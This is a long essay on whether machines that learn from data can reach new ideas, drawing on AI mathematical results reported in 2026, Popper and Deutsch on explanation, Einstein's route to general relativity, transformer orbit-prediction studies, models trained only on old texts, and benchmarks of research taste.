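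A model trained to imitate people can outperform them. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network only on chess games between players rated up to 1,000, roughly casual level. When it always chose the move it gave the highest probability, it played at about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes but often agree on the good move, so the most likely move is better than what any one of them would usually play. The method failed with games by players rated up to 1,500, perhaps because their mistakes were less varied. It also can't find a good move that hardly anybody plays.

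A model can also learn some evaluation by imitation. Its training text includes referees' reports, corrections and accounts of failed attempts, so a model trained only to predict text can criticise a draft and improve it, though not very reliably. Such a model could run in a loop, proposing, criticising and revising. Sutton's account of discovery would still hold, because the loop consists of trial and evaluation. But his conclusion about what supervised learning can produce would be weaker, since the model would have learned both trial and evaluation from text.

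### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are the best test of these mechanisms, because the answers could not have been in the training data. Trained machines began to solve such problems in 2026.

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, and rescaling the grid can give slightly more. Erdős guessed that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the number of pairs would grow more slowly than n^1.01, or n to any other fixed power above 1. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit. Most mathematicians had assumed for 80 years that Erdős was right, according to Smithsonian Magazine, so a machine that only repeated the prevailing opinion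 would have tried to prove the conjecture. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it the first result by an autonomous AI that he found "exciting in itself".

Results then came faster. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 6 October the company released 372 results at once, by the count in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Most of them came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

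On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant stays easy to calculate as the table grows, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent does not. For a table with n rows, Anthropic showed that the work of calculating the permanent grows at least about as fast as exp((log n)^(4/3)), and OpenAI got a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3 (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

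This looks like what Merton called a multiple discovery, since both companies' models had presumably learned from much the same literature. But the two teams may also have chosen the problem for the same reasons, and one team's announcement may have led the other to announce sooner.

### A proof on the third day

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a more detailed example of what a system started with. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed it in the late 2000s to find out whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster on random inputs. The best-known quantum speedups depend on a rare pattern in the input. If the conjecture is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about a random string of bits with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs.

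Earlier researchers had shown that if a quantum computer looks at its input T times, its probability of saying yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can imitate it by estimating this polynomial. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), published by the startup Physical Superintelligence, gives a small example with four bits:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

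Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5. A bit's influence is the square of the change from flipping it, averaged over all inputs, so x₄ has an influence of 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. The influence of x₁ is 0.02, because x₁ affects f only in the half of inputs where x₂ is 1. An ordinary computer should therefore read x₄ first.

The conjecture is that some bit has a reasonably large influence, however many bits there are. More exactly, if f stays between 0 and 1 and has degree d and variance v, then the largest influence is at least some fixed power of v/d. The ordinary computer can read that bit, fill in its value, and look for the next influential one. It stops when f hardly varies any more, and can then estimate the quantum computer's output.

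PSI ran its own research system on copies of a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day. The proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. PSI then gave the system related problems, and it improved the result twice while working on them. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the final version shows that, for a fixed variance, some bit has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶. He doesn't know how much of the result came from PSI's system and how much from the model.

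Much of the proof was already in the literature. PSI credits ideas from Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang, and from David Reimer. In 2023 Lovett and Zhang had shown that the conjecture would follow from results they had already proved, if someone could extend a well-known inequality of Michel Talagrand's. Reimer, working on a different question in the 1990s, had proved that the chance of two events both happening for separate reasons is at most the product of their chances. In August 2026 four researchers at Stanford had also settled the special case where the quantum computer must read its input in a number of batches fixed in advance.

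The proof's new contribution was to join these lines of work and extend them far enough to reach the full conjecture. The Stanford researchers, who have read the proof closely, wrote that it brings everything together "in a rather magical way". Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. The result fits Oppenheimer's case well, because specialists who badly wanted to solve the problem had had access to all the main parts for at least three years without putting them together.

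### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case for anyone who thinks machines only recombine what they have learned. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel in March 2026 that proving it would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function

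ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

extended to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, he thought it very probable that every s for which ζ(s) = 0 has a real part of exactly ½. If so, the number of primes up to X differs from a smooth formula by only about √X, give or take a logarithm. The generalised hypothesis says the same about a large family of related functions.

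Anthropic asked its model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis in the summer. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 copies of itself check the details, while staff offered little more than encouragement such as "keep going". Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a new result about how many of the zeros lie on Riemann's line, which Anthropic described as an unintended by-product. The number theorist James Maynard said none of these approaches could lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

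The successful attempt took a different route and had an expert guide. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude in repeated sessions over months. By his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had directed the sessions towards combining two quite different ideas that already worked in a simplified setting. His timeline of the final stage begins with one of OpenAI's results of 6 October and ends with the proof on 16 November.

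The starting point was an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used around 1970 for a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, where a root that repeats m times, called a root of multiplicity m, counts as m roots. This rule can limit how many solutions an equation has. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a tenfold root at every solution, the equation has at most 1,000/10 = 100 solutions. For a given degree, higher multiplicity gives a stronger bound.

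Differentiating a polynomial shows whether a root repeats, but a whole number can't be differentiated in the ordinary sense, so Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute for multiplicity. They used theta lifts, a known construction that turns one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries, and chained many of them together so that each lift served as one more repetition. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, which means a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge singles this out as a line that would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

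Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both known. Using a chain of lifts in place of multiplicity seems to be the new connection that Tao had said the problem might need. Tao's first impression, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was that the proof uses "the full power of modern developments" in two large areas of number theory. But this account comes from one of the participants, within days of the event, and he says he hasn't yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. Other mathematicians may decide that a different step was the important one.

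The result is more certain than the account of how it was found. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code without a conventional paper. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four checks: experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves that exact statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. All of this took about a day. One checker went through the whole proof in less than half an hour, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

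A human attempt that appeared on the same day shows how much difference such a verifier makes. Torres recounts that Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof without AI, and that a specialist had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the draft's release, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

Few people expected the Riemann proof so soon. The forecasting site Metaculus had put it at around 2035, according to Mowshowitz, and Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated about 2050. But AI had already come closer by proving that none of the zeros in question is more than 3/8 from Riemann's line, as Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Before that, nobody had excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width.

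### How new the ideas were

Some of the year's results continue research that people had begun. In September Tao (2026) described how Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had used AI to show that several equations for fluids can break down when a smooth outside force acts on them. They used a strategy from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, in which small, fast ripples are repeatedly added to a flow and the slower motion amplifies each set until it dominates the flow. Alpöge and Buckmaster's later proof for the Navier–Stokes equations, without any outside force, also follows a route that specialists had expected to work, which is to find an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one lies close by.

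OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is at the other extreme. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She first thought the paper was horribly written, and that its central recursive construction was strange and resembled neither of the two standard ones. She called it "some alien craziness". She had been reading for only an evening, so the construction may come to look more familiar. Still, it is hard to describe the proof as copying when a leading expert on the problem couldn't identify a source for the construction.

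The strongest evidence against the sceptics' premise is a result that contradicts what most experts believed and that OpenAI's model can't have learned from the literature. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows takes about n³ steps by the schoolbook method. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81, and researchers have been lowering it ever since. Many expected the lowest possible exponent, called ω, to be 2. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October and proved on 24 November that no method can do better. For tables with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the new method takes about a billion steps, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method and 100 million if the exponent were 2. Aaronson had expected any proof that ω is above 2 to be almost as hard as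 the most famous open problem in his field.

The models had relevant experience. Each had trained on far more mathematics than any person could read, and the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, according to a specialist whom Torres cites. The results refute the claim that a machine that learns from data can find only what the data contain. They fit the rival view, that discoveries come from earlier knowledge plus search, at least as well as Oppenheimer's own work does.

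In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object that these are not proper proofs. They define a proof as something that people can share and understand, and that gives them insight. 17 million lines of Lean don't meet that definition. They are right that mathematicians want understanding, and Krasiński similarly remarked that solving Einstein's equations matters less than interpreting the solution. But whether a machine found something true that was not in its data doesn't depend on whether people understand the proof. Some machine proofs are also quite readable. The Stanford researchers wrote an exposition of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof within days of its announcement.

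A Lean check can also leave a paper's written argument unverified. Alexander Bastounis and colleagues, whose work Torres describes, found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper does not match the argument in the paper. The theorem can be right even if the written explanation is wrong, so anyone who wants to know which ideas a machine used has to look at the Lean proof.

People also supplied the questions. Riemann stated his in 1859 and Erdős his in 1946, both precisely enough for a computer to check an answer. The machines sometimes had to invent intermediate goals, such as the strange construction in the Unique Games proof, but the question always defined what would count as success. A physicist who notices that an old theory doesn't fit has no precisely stated problem to work on, and no checker that can verify a new theory in half an hour.

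## Whether a new explanation can come from old data

Observations don't imply a physical theory the way axioms imply a theorem. Newton's law of gravity covers every body at every time, but people have observed very few of them. The case for untrained insight is strongest here, because someone who had all the data and could deduce everything that follows from them would still seem to need something more to reach a new explanation.

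### Popper and Deutsch

The philosopher Karl Popper argued from the 1930s onwards that scientists guess their theories and then try to prove them wrong, rather than deriving them from observations. One black swan disproves the theory that all swans are white, which no number of white swans could prove. Popper also argued that people need a problem or an expectation before they can observe anything. To show this, he once started a lecture in Vienna by telling physics students to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they observed, and the students asked what they should observe.

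Popper held that people and animals are born with expectations, and that new knowledge is mostly a modification of old knowledge. His argument therefore counts against Locke's view that the mind starts as a blank sheet, and it agrees with the mathematics of learning, in which a learner can't choose a hypothesis from data without a prior. It gives little support to the view that discoverers need no earlier knowledge.

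David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, built on Popper's view. He thinks science looks for explanations that are hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is grieving for her daughter, but another god with another grief would explain it equally well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to vary. It implies that the southern hemisphere has summer while the northern one has winter, and a different tilt would give different seasons.

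Deutsch has long applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could think about anything a person can. LCFI's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a summary of one of his older talks, includes his view that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. More recently, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him whether a future GPT-8 would convince him if it solved quantum gravity and could explain how. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch replied that nobody can test for general intelligence the way they test software. He thinks we recognise it in people from their history of choosing what matters to them. Science, he says, is about "seeing a problem, guessing at explanations, criticizing and testing them", not extracting theories from data.

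This describes what Deutsch thinks machines lack, but doesn't show that they lack it. He says in nav.al's *Deutsch Files III* that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it. Popper's account also gives less reason to rule out machines than Deutsch's conclusion suggests. If theories are guesses, and criticism separates the good ones from the bad, it shouldn't matter who or what does the guessing. A language model can guess, but it would also need the means of testing that Sutton asks for and a reason to guess about one thing rather than another.

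### Three kinds of inference

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a more specific case using the American philosopher Charles Peirce's classification of reasoning, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans. In deduction, we know the rule that all the beans in the bag are white, and we know that these beans came from the bag, so we conclude that they are white. In induction, we see that these beans from the bag are white and infer the rule. In abduction, we know the rule, find some white beans on the table, and guess that they came from the bag, because that would explain their colour. Zahavy also counts it as abduction when someone proposes a new rule because no known rule explains a surprising fact.

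He grants that language models are good at induction and improving quickly at deduction. In January 2026 he thought a model that started from Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. The evidence for this has since grown stronger. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes results from TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and run calculations, got 98 per cent right at less than three dollars a problem.

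Zahavy objects that the assumptions themselves came from neither induction nor deduction. They couldn't come from deduction because they were its starting point. He argues that they couldn't come from induction either, because Newton's theory left almost no error to learn from. The one known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, which is an ellipse that slowly turns. After astronomers had allowed for the pull of the other planets, the ellipse still turned 43 arcseconds too far each century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Mercury circles the Sun about 415 times in a century, which is about 538 million arcseconds, so a network trained to predict the positions of planets would have had almost no error to correct.

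A small error can still be strong evidence. The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was more than ten times the uncertainty of the measurements, so astronomers knew it was real. They suspected an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. This was a sensible guess, because the same reasoning about Uranus had led them to Neptune in 1846. Zahavy is right that a system built only to reduce its average error would have had almost no reason to look further, but a system that kept a list of facts no theory explained would have included Mercury's orbit.

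Einstein started from a conflict between two theories, not from Mercury. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, but Einstein's special relativity of 1905 doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light. Anyone who compared the two theories could see the conflict. Zahavy accepts that a model might find such a contradiction in the literature, much as it finds a bug in a program, but he thinks finding the right repair is a different problem.

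### What Einstein had

Most of the materials for the repair already existed.

| What general relativity used | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| All bodies fall equally fast | Galileo, Newton, and Loránd Eötvös, who confirmed it to about one part in a billion |
| Energy has mass, and nothing outruns light | Einstein's special relativity |
| Space and time form one four-dimensional geometry | Hermann Minkowski, in 1908 |
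| No state of motion should be privileged | Ernst Mach |
| A single mathematical object for energy, momentum and pressure | Max Laue, in 1911 |
| The mathematics of curved spaces | Bernhard Riemann and his successors, through Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann |
| Weak gravity must follow Newton's law | Two centuries of astronomy |

The most important missing piece came to Einstein in 1907, while he was writing a review of special relativity. He realized that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and he called this the happiest thought of his life. In Newton's theory, a body has an inertial mass, which resists being pushed, and a gravitational mass, which gravity pulls on. All bodies fall equally fast only because the two masses are equal, which the theory doesn't explain. Einstein proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, which physicists call the equivalence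 principle, so the equality of the two masses needs no further explanation.

The principle has consequences that nobody had observed. Suppose a rocket far from any star accelerates at a rate g, and a lamp on its floor shines at the ceiling, a height h above. The light takes about h/c seconds to arrive, where c is the speed of light, and meanwhile the ceiling gains a speed of gh/c. The ceiling is moving away from the light, so the light looks redder there, by a fraction

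gh/c²

If gravity is equivalent to acceleration, light that climbs a tower on Earth must redden by the same fraction as light that climbs the same height in a rocket accelerating at 9.8 m/s². The fraction is about 2.5 parts in 10¹⁵ for a height of 22.5 metres. Robert Pound and Glen Rebka measured the effect over that height at Harvard in 1960.

Einstein also had to connect gravity with geometry. One route he used was a spinning disc. According to special relativity, measuring rods shrink in the direction of their motion, so rods laid along the moving rim shrink while rods laid along a radius don't. More rods fit around the rim, and the measured circumference divided by the diameter becomes

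π / √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the speed of the rim. At 60 per cent of the speed of light the ratio is 3.93 instead of 3.14. Euclid's geometry fails on the disc, whose rim is accelerating, so by the equivalence principle it should fail where there is gravity too.

In 1912 Einstein asked Grossmann for help with the mathematics. They soon came close to the final equations, but wrongly concluded that these didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak, and gave them up. Einstein then spent more than two years on equations that were worse. He returned to the earlier approach in the autumn of 1915, and in November he found that the new theory turns Mercury's orbit by an extra

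3πr₀ / a(1 − e²)

radians on each trip. Here r₀ is the Sun's gravitational radius of about 3 kilometres, a is Mercury's average distance from the Sun, and e describes how stretched the orbit is. This comes to 43 arcseconds a century.

So Einstein did have feedback from old data, at least near the end, because his abandoned equations had given the wrong figure for Mercury. But the right figure would not have been enough. In 1898 a German schoolteacher, Paul Gerber, had published the same formula as Einstein's, but he derived it from assumptions about the speed of gravity that other physicists found unconvincing. The data also left room for other theories. Einstein took seriously one by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, which was compatible with special relativity and in which all bodies fall equally fast. It got Mercury wrong and implied that gravity doesn't bend light.

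### Whether the thought needed a body

Zahavy believes that Einstein reached the equivalence principle by simulating physical sensations, and that a language model can't do this because it has never felt anything. He points out that Einstein said words seemed to play no role in his thinking. As a remedy, Zahavy suggests connecting models to simulated worlds where they can act, for instance by cutting the cable of a lift.

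The feeling of weightlessness may have helped Einstein, but his idea doesn't depend on it. Newton's equations already imply that a falling person and a stone released beside them speed up together, so the stone stays beside them. Someone who had never fallen could work that out. Einstein's unusual step was to treat it as a fact about gravity itself, and it isn't obvious how feeling weightless would justify that.

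The ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a hidden rule from a few examples, also provide some direct evidence about abduction. Zahavy accepts that they test part of it. In the newer ARC-AGI-3, the solver enters a small game without instructions and has to discover the rules by acting. The organisers had expected machines to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra matched human efficiency in September 2026. A machine can therefore efficiently form and test hypotheses about an unfamiliar world, at least when the world is small and responds immediately. Einstein had to work without being sure that there were rules he could discover, whereas these games were designed to have them.

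### New combinations of old concepts

A common reply to Zahavy is that new ideas are mostly old concepts joined together, so they don't require a special kind of inference. Arthur Koestler argued in *The Act of Creation* (1964) that creativity comes from connecting two ways of thinking that people had kept apart, which he called bisociation. Pinheiro considers in *AI Creativity* (2026) whether the same idea can explain creativity in machines. General relativity seems to fit, since Einstein connected gravity to acceleration and then both to the geometry of curved spaces. Mathematicians had already developed the language for this, so he didn't have to invent one, as Collins thinks frontier scientists must.

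This reply leaves out how a solver would find a useful combination among so many. A physicist who knew 10,000 concepts could pair them in about 50 million ways, and considering each pair for a minute would take 95 years without sleep. A thousand copies of a language model, each working at the same speed, would need about five weeks. But most pairs lead nowhere, and even "gravity and acceleration" explains nothing until somebody says how the two are related. The solver also needs some way to recognize that this pair deserves years of work.

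The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was a clue in this case, because it was a very exact coincidence that Newton's theory left unexplained. A system searching for combinations of concepts that would remove such coincidences might well have ranked this one high. Nobody has shown that it would then have found the rest of general relativity. Concepts also change when scientists combine them. For example, "time" in relativity is no longer the single time of Newton's theory. Oppenheimer thought that much of the work in using an analogy is finding where it fails.

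### Orbits without gravity

An older discovery is easier to test. Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also finds the force.

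The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, using only a small share of the correct answers. If the network had been using something like Newton's law, it should have needed very little of this extra training.

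The forces it produced were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's forces in five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time. One of them was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

where m₁ is one of the two masses and the distance doesn't appear at all. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a second model, the same procedure recovered Newton's law in every sample. They conclude that the transformer had learned a collection of rules of thumb.

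Something similar happened with the board game Othello. A model that nearly always chose legal moves often got the board wrong when it was trained to draw the position. But the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one, so the model had kept roughly what it needed to predict moves.

The planetary test was partly unfair, because Newton's law depends on the planets' masses and the network could hardly have worked those out from positions alone. All bodies fall equally fast, so a light planet follows the same orbit whatever its mass. But the network also got the effect of distance wrong, which it should have got right even without the masses if it had learned the law.

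In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a reason for the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 strips and treated every strip as a separate word. The network started with no information that strip 3,000 lies next to strip 3,001, and even after 20 billion tokens its map of space was too blurred to calculate distances, or a force that depends on them.

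Liu and colleagues gave their own transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to recover from such errors. It then predicted well but still hadn't found Newton's law. Given 100 past positions, the network had learned to describe an orbit by its shape, as Kepler did: its internal activity encoded the length and width of the ellipse almost exactly, and the force much less well.

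They then let it see only the last two positions. It takes more than two points to determine an ellipse, but two are enough for Newton's method:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

where Δt is the time between positions. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the Sun. A network limited to two positions has to calculate the acceleration, which for a given planet is proportional to the force. The researchers could now read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly.

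The data were the same in both cases, so the difference came from an inductive bias, the assumption that the next moment depends only on the most recent ones. A learner could make this very general assumption without knowing any physics. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two. They also knew to look for a force inside the network, which did not output a law itself. Their task was also easier than the original one, because their simulated suns all had the same mass.

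The network with the longer memory predicted better because it could average out noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore have favoured a Keplerian model over a Newtonian one, which supports Deutsch's view that an explanation is something other than a good prediction. Newton also had a lot of evidence that a network trained only on planetary orbits lacks. He knew how fast things fall on Earth, and that the Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are, so he could compare the Moon's acceleration with a falling apple's. The Moon's is about 1/3,600 as large, as expected if gravity weakens with the square of the distance.

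### Giving a machine only old books

The most direct test would give a machine only the knowledge available to Einstein. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. In 2026, David Benrimoh, David Harel and colleagues proposed a general procedure called the Einstein test. After developers submit their system, a committee picks a past breakthrough and collects the knowledge that came before it. The system learns from that collection, and the testers give it the problems that scientists of the time couldn't solve. They also supply the result of any experiment it requests that people could have done then. Finally, they compare its answer with the historical one.

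The test needs a cut-off-date model, which is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen year. Telling an ordinary chatbot to forget everything after 1911 isn't enough. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

In 2026, Michael Hla built a language model with 3.3 billion weights and trained it on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He then gave it descriptions of some of the observations that led to modern physics and prompted it for explanations. Its best answers suggested that light consists of definite quantities of energy, which is close to Einstein's proposal of 1905, and that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. The model didn't develop either suggestion into a theory, and many of its other answers were confused.

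The failures are hard to interpret because the model is small. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 1,500 times as much text. A model that can't solve the problems in an 1890s physics textbook is bound to fail at relativity, even if the knowledge of 1900 was enough to discover it. Testers could first check whether the model can solve such textbook problems. They could also train a second model of the same size on modern text and see whether it can at least follow Einstein's argument after reading it.

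*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and learned from 54 billion tokens. Talkie is larger still, with 13 billion weights, and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published up to about 1930. That text already included relativity, but one could test Talkie on later ideas, such as nuclear fission or Oppenheimer and Snyder's collapsing star. Even Talkie learned from less than a hundredth as much text as V4-Pro, and most of the important physics papers of the time were in German.

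Keeping later knowledge out of a collection of old texts is difficult. An old book may contain a modern editor's introduction, and a library catalogue may give the wrong date. Talkie's developers avoided modern AI software for turning scanned pages into text, because it can insert present-day facts, and used older software that makes more ordinary mistakes. They also filtered the collection for anachronisms, but Talkie could still answer some questions about the Second World War and its aftermath.

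Later knowledge can also leak in when developers teach the model to hold a conversation, if a modern model writes the examples or grades the answers. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues restricted their examples to vocabulary from the historical sources. They also wrote a test with 2,344 historical events to check that the model has learned about earlier events but not later ones.

A success would be hard to interpret even if no later text had leaked into the training data, because the person who writes the prompt knows the answer. In 1900 the relevant facts were mixed in with thousands of others, and most physicists didn't think they belonged together. Someone who lists three of them together in a prompt has already done part of Einstein's work, and someone who describes an observer in a sealed, accelerating box has done most of it.

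The person reading a model's answers can also give it too much help. If the model gives a thousand answers and Hla or anyone else picks out the one that resembles Einstein's, that person acts as a verifier that Einstein didn't have. Some of the resemblance may also come from the old books. The mathematician William Clifford suggested in 1870 that the motion of matter might be a variation in the curvature of space. A model that repeated Clifford would sound much like Einstein without having any of the reasoning that made the idea useful.

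A fairer test would require the model to choose the relevant facts itself and derive a prediction it could not have read, and it would count every attempt. Current models can already take a version of this test on discoveries made after their training. None has yet proposed a new theory of nature comparable to general relativity that experiments then confirmed.

### Choosing what to pursue

Researchers have begun to measure models' "research taste", their ability to judge what is worth trying. The results depend heavily on whether the model is shown the outcomes of its choices.

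Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting data for pretraining. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared each model with the best human attempt. People and models only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent did all the programming, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Everyone had up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, so it would typically need about 17 hours to match a result that took the expert 40. The plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems themselves and deliberately made them easy to score with quick feedback.

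Models do much worse when they have to judge ideas that nobody has tried. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score proposals for research on AI safety, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed clearly. In August, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60 per cent of the pairs, while another human would do so in an estimated 77 per cent. Guessing would average 50 per cent, but with so few pairs it would often score five points higher or lower. Two other strong models of the time, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to chance.

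Baig and colleagues estimate that the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before the discussions, so people aren't very good at this either, or at least they don't share one standard. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, when the two proposals addressed different questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by language models with the work that human researchers in four areas of computing went on to do. The models were better at finding the directions that people pursued than at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from models gave the lowest ratings to those unlike anything in the human papers, which is some evidence that these weren't neglected opportunities.

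However, agreement with experts is a doubtful standard for judging the rarest ideas. According to a well-known story, Max Planck advised Einstein in 1913 to stop working on gravity, because he wouldn't succeed, and nobody would believe him if he did. Planck was one of the best judges of physics alive and had supported special relativity early on. Einstein's proposal would have scored poorly on a test like TASTE. Scoring it by results would have meant waiting until 1919, when astronomers measured the bending of starlight during an eclipse.

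## What the comparison implies for building general intelligence

People are so far the only example of a mind that can propose a theory like general relativity. Researchers trying to build a machine that can do so often compare its training with the way people got their abilities, but they disagree about which part of training corresponds to evolution and which to a lifetime of learning. If the trillions of words a model is trained on correspond to a childhood, the model learns thousands of times less efficiently than a child. But if they correspond to evolution, that comparison is unfair, because it leaves out the half a billion years of natural selection that shaped the child's brain.

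### Pretraining as evolution

Pretraining changes a model's weights in many small steps, a process called gradient descent. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares this process to evolution, and compares a person's lifetime to the trained model reading a prompt. The weights no longer change at that point, but the model can still pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt (in-context learning).

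The comparison explains some differences between people and machines that otherwise look like defects in the machines. Pretraining is slow and needs far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime, but in-context learning is quick, like human learning. Training a network on a new skill can also erase an old one. This seldom happens to people, but species do lose abilities this way, as cave fish lost their sight.

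There is also a mathematical resemblance. Suppose leg length in a population follows a bell curve with variance V, children inherit it exactly, and each extra centimetre multiplies the number of offspring by e^s. In the next generation, the average leg is then longer by

V × s

centimetres. Gradient descent changes each weight by the slope of the penalty times a number called the learning rate. Here s is the slope of the logarithm of fitness, and V does the job of the learning rate. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, derives a more general version, in which a line of descent climbs this slope with random noise added. But natural selection has to find the slope by letting variants live and die, whereas the training software calculates it for every weight at once.

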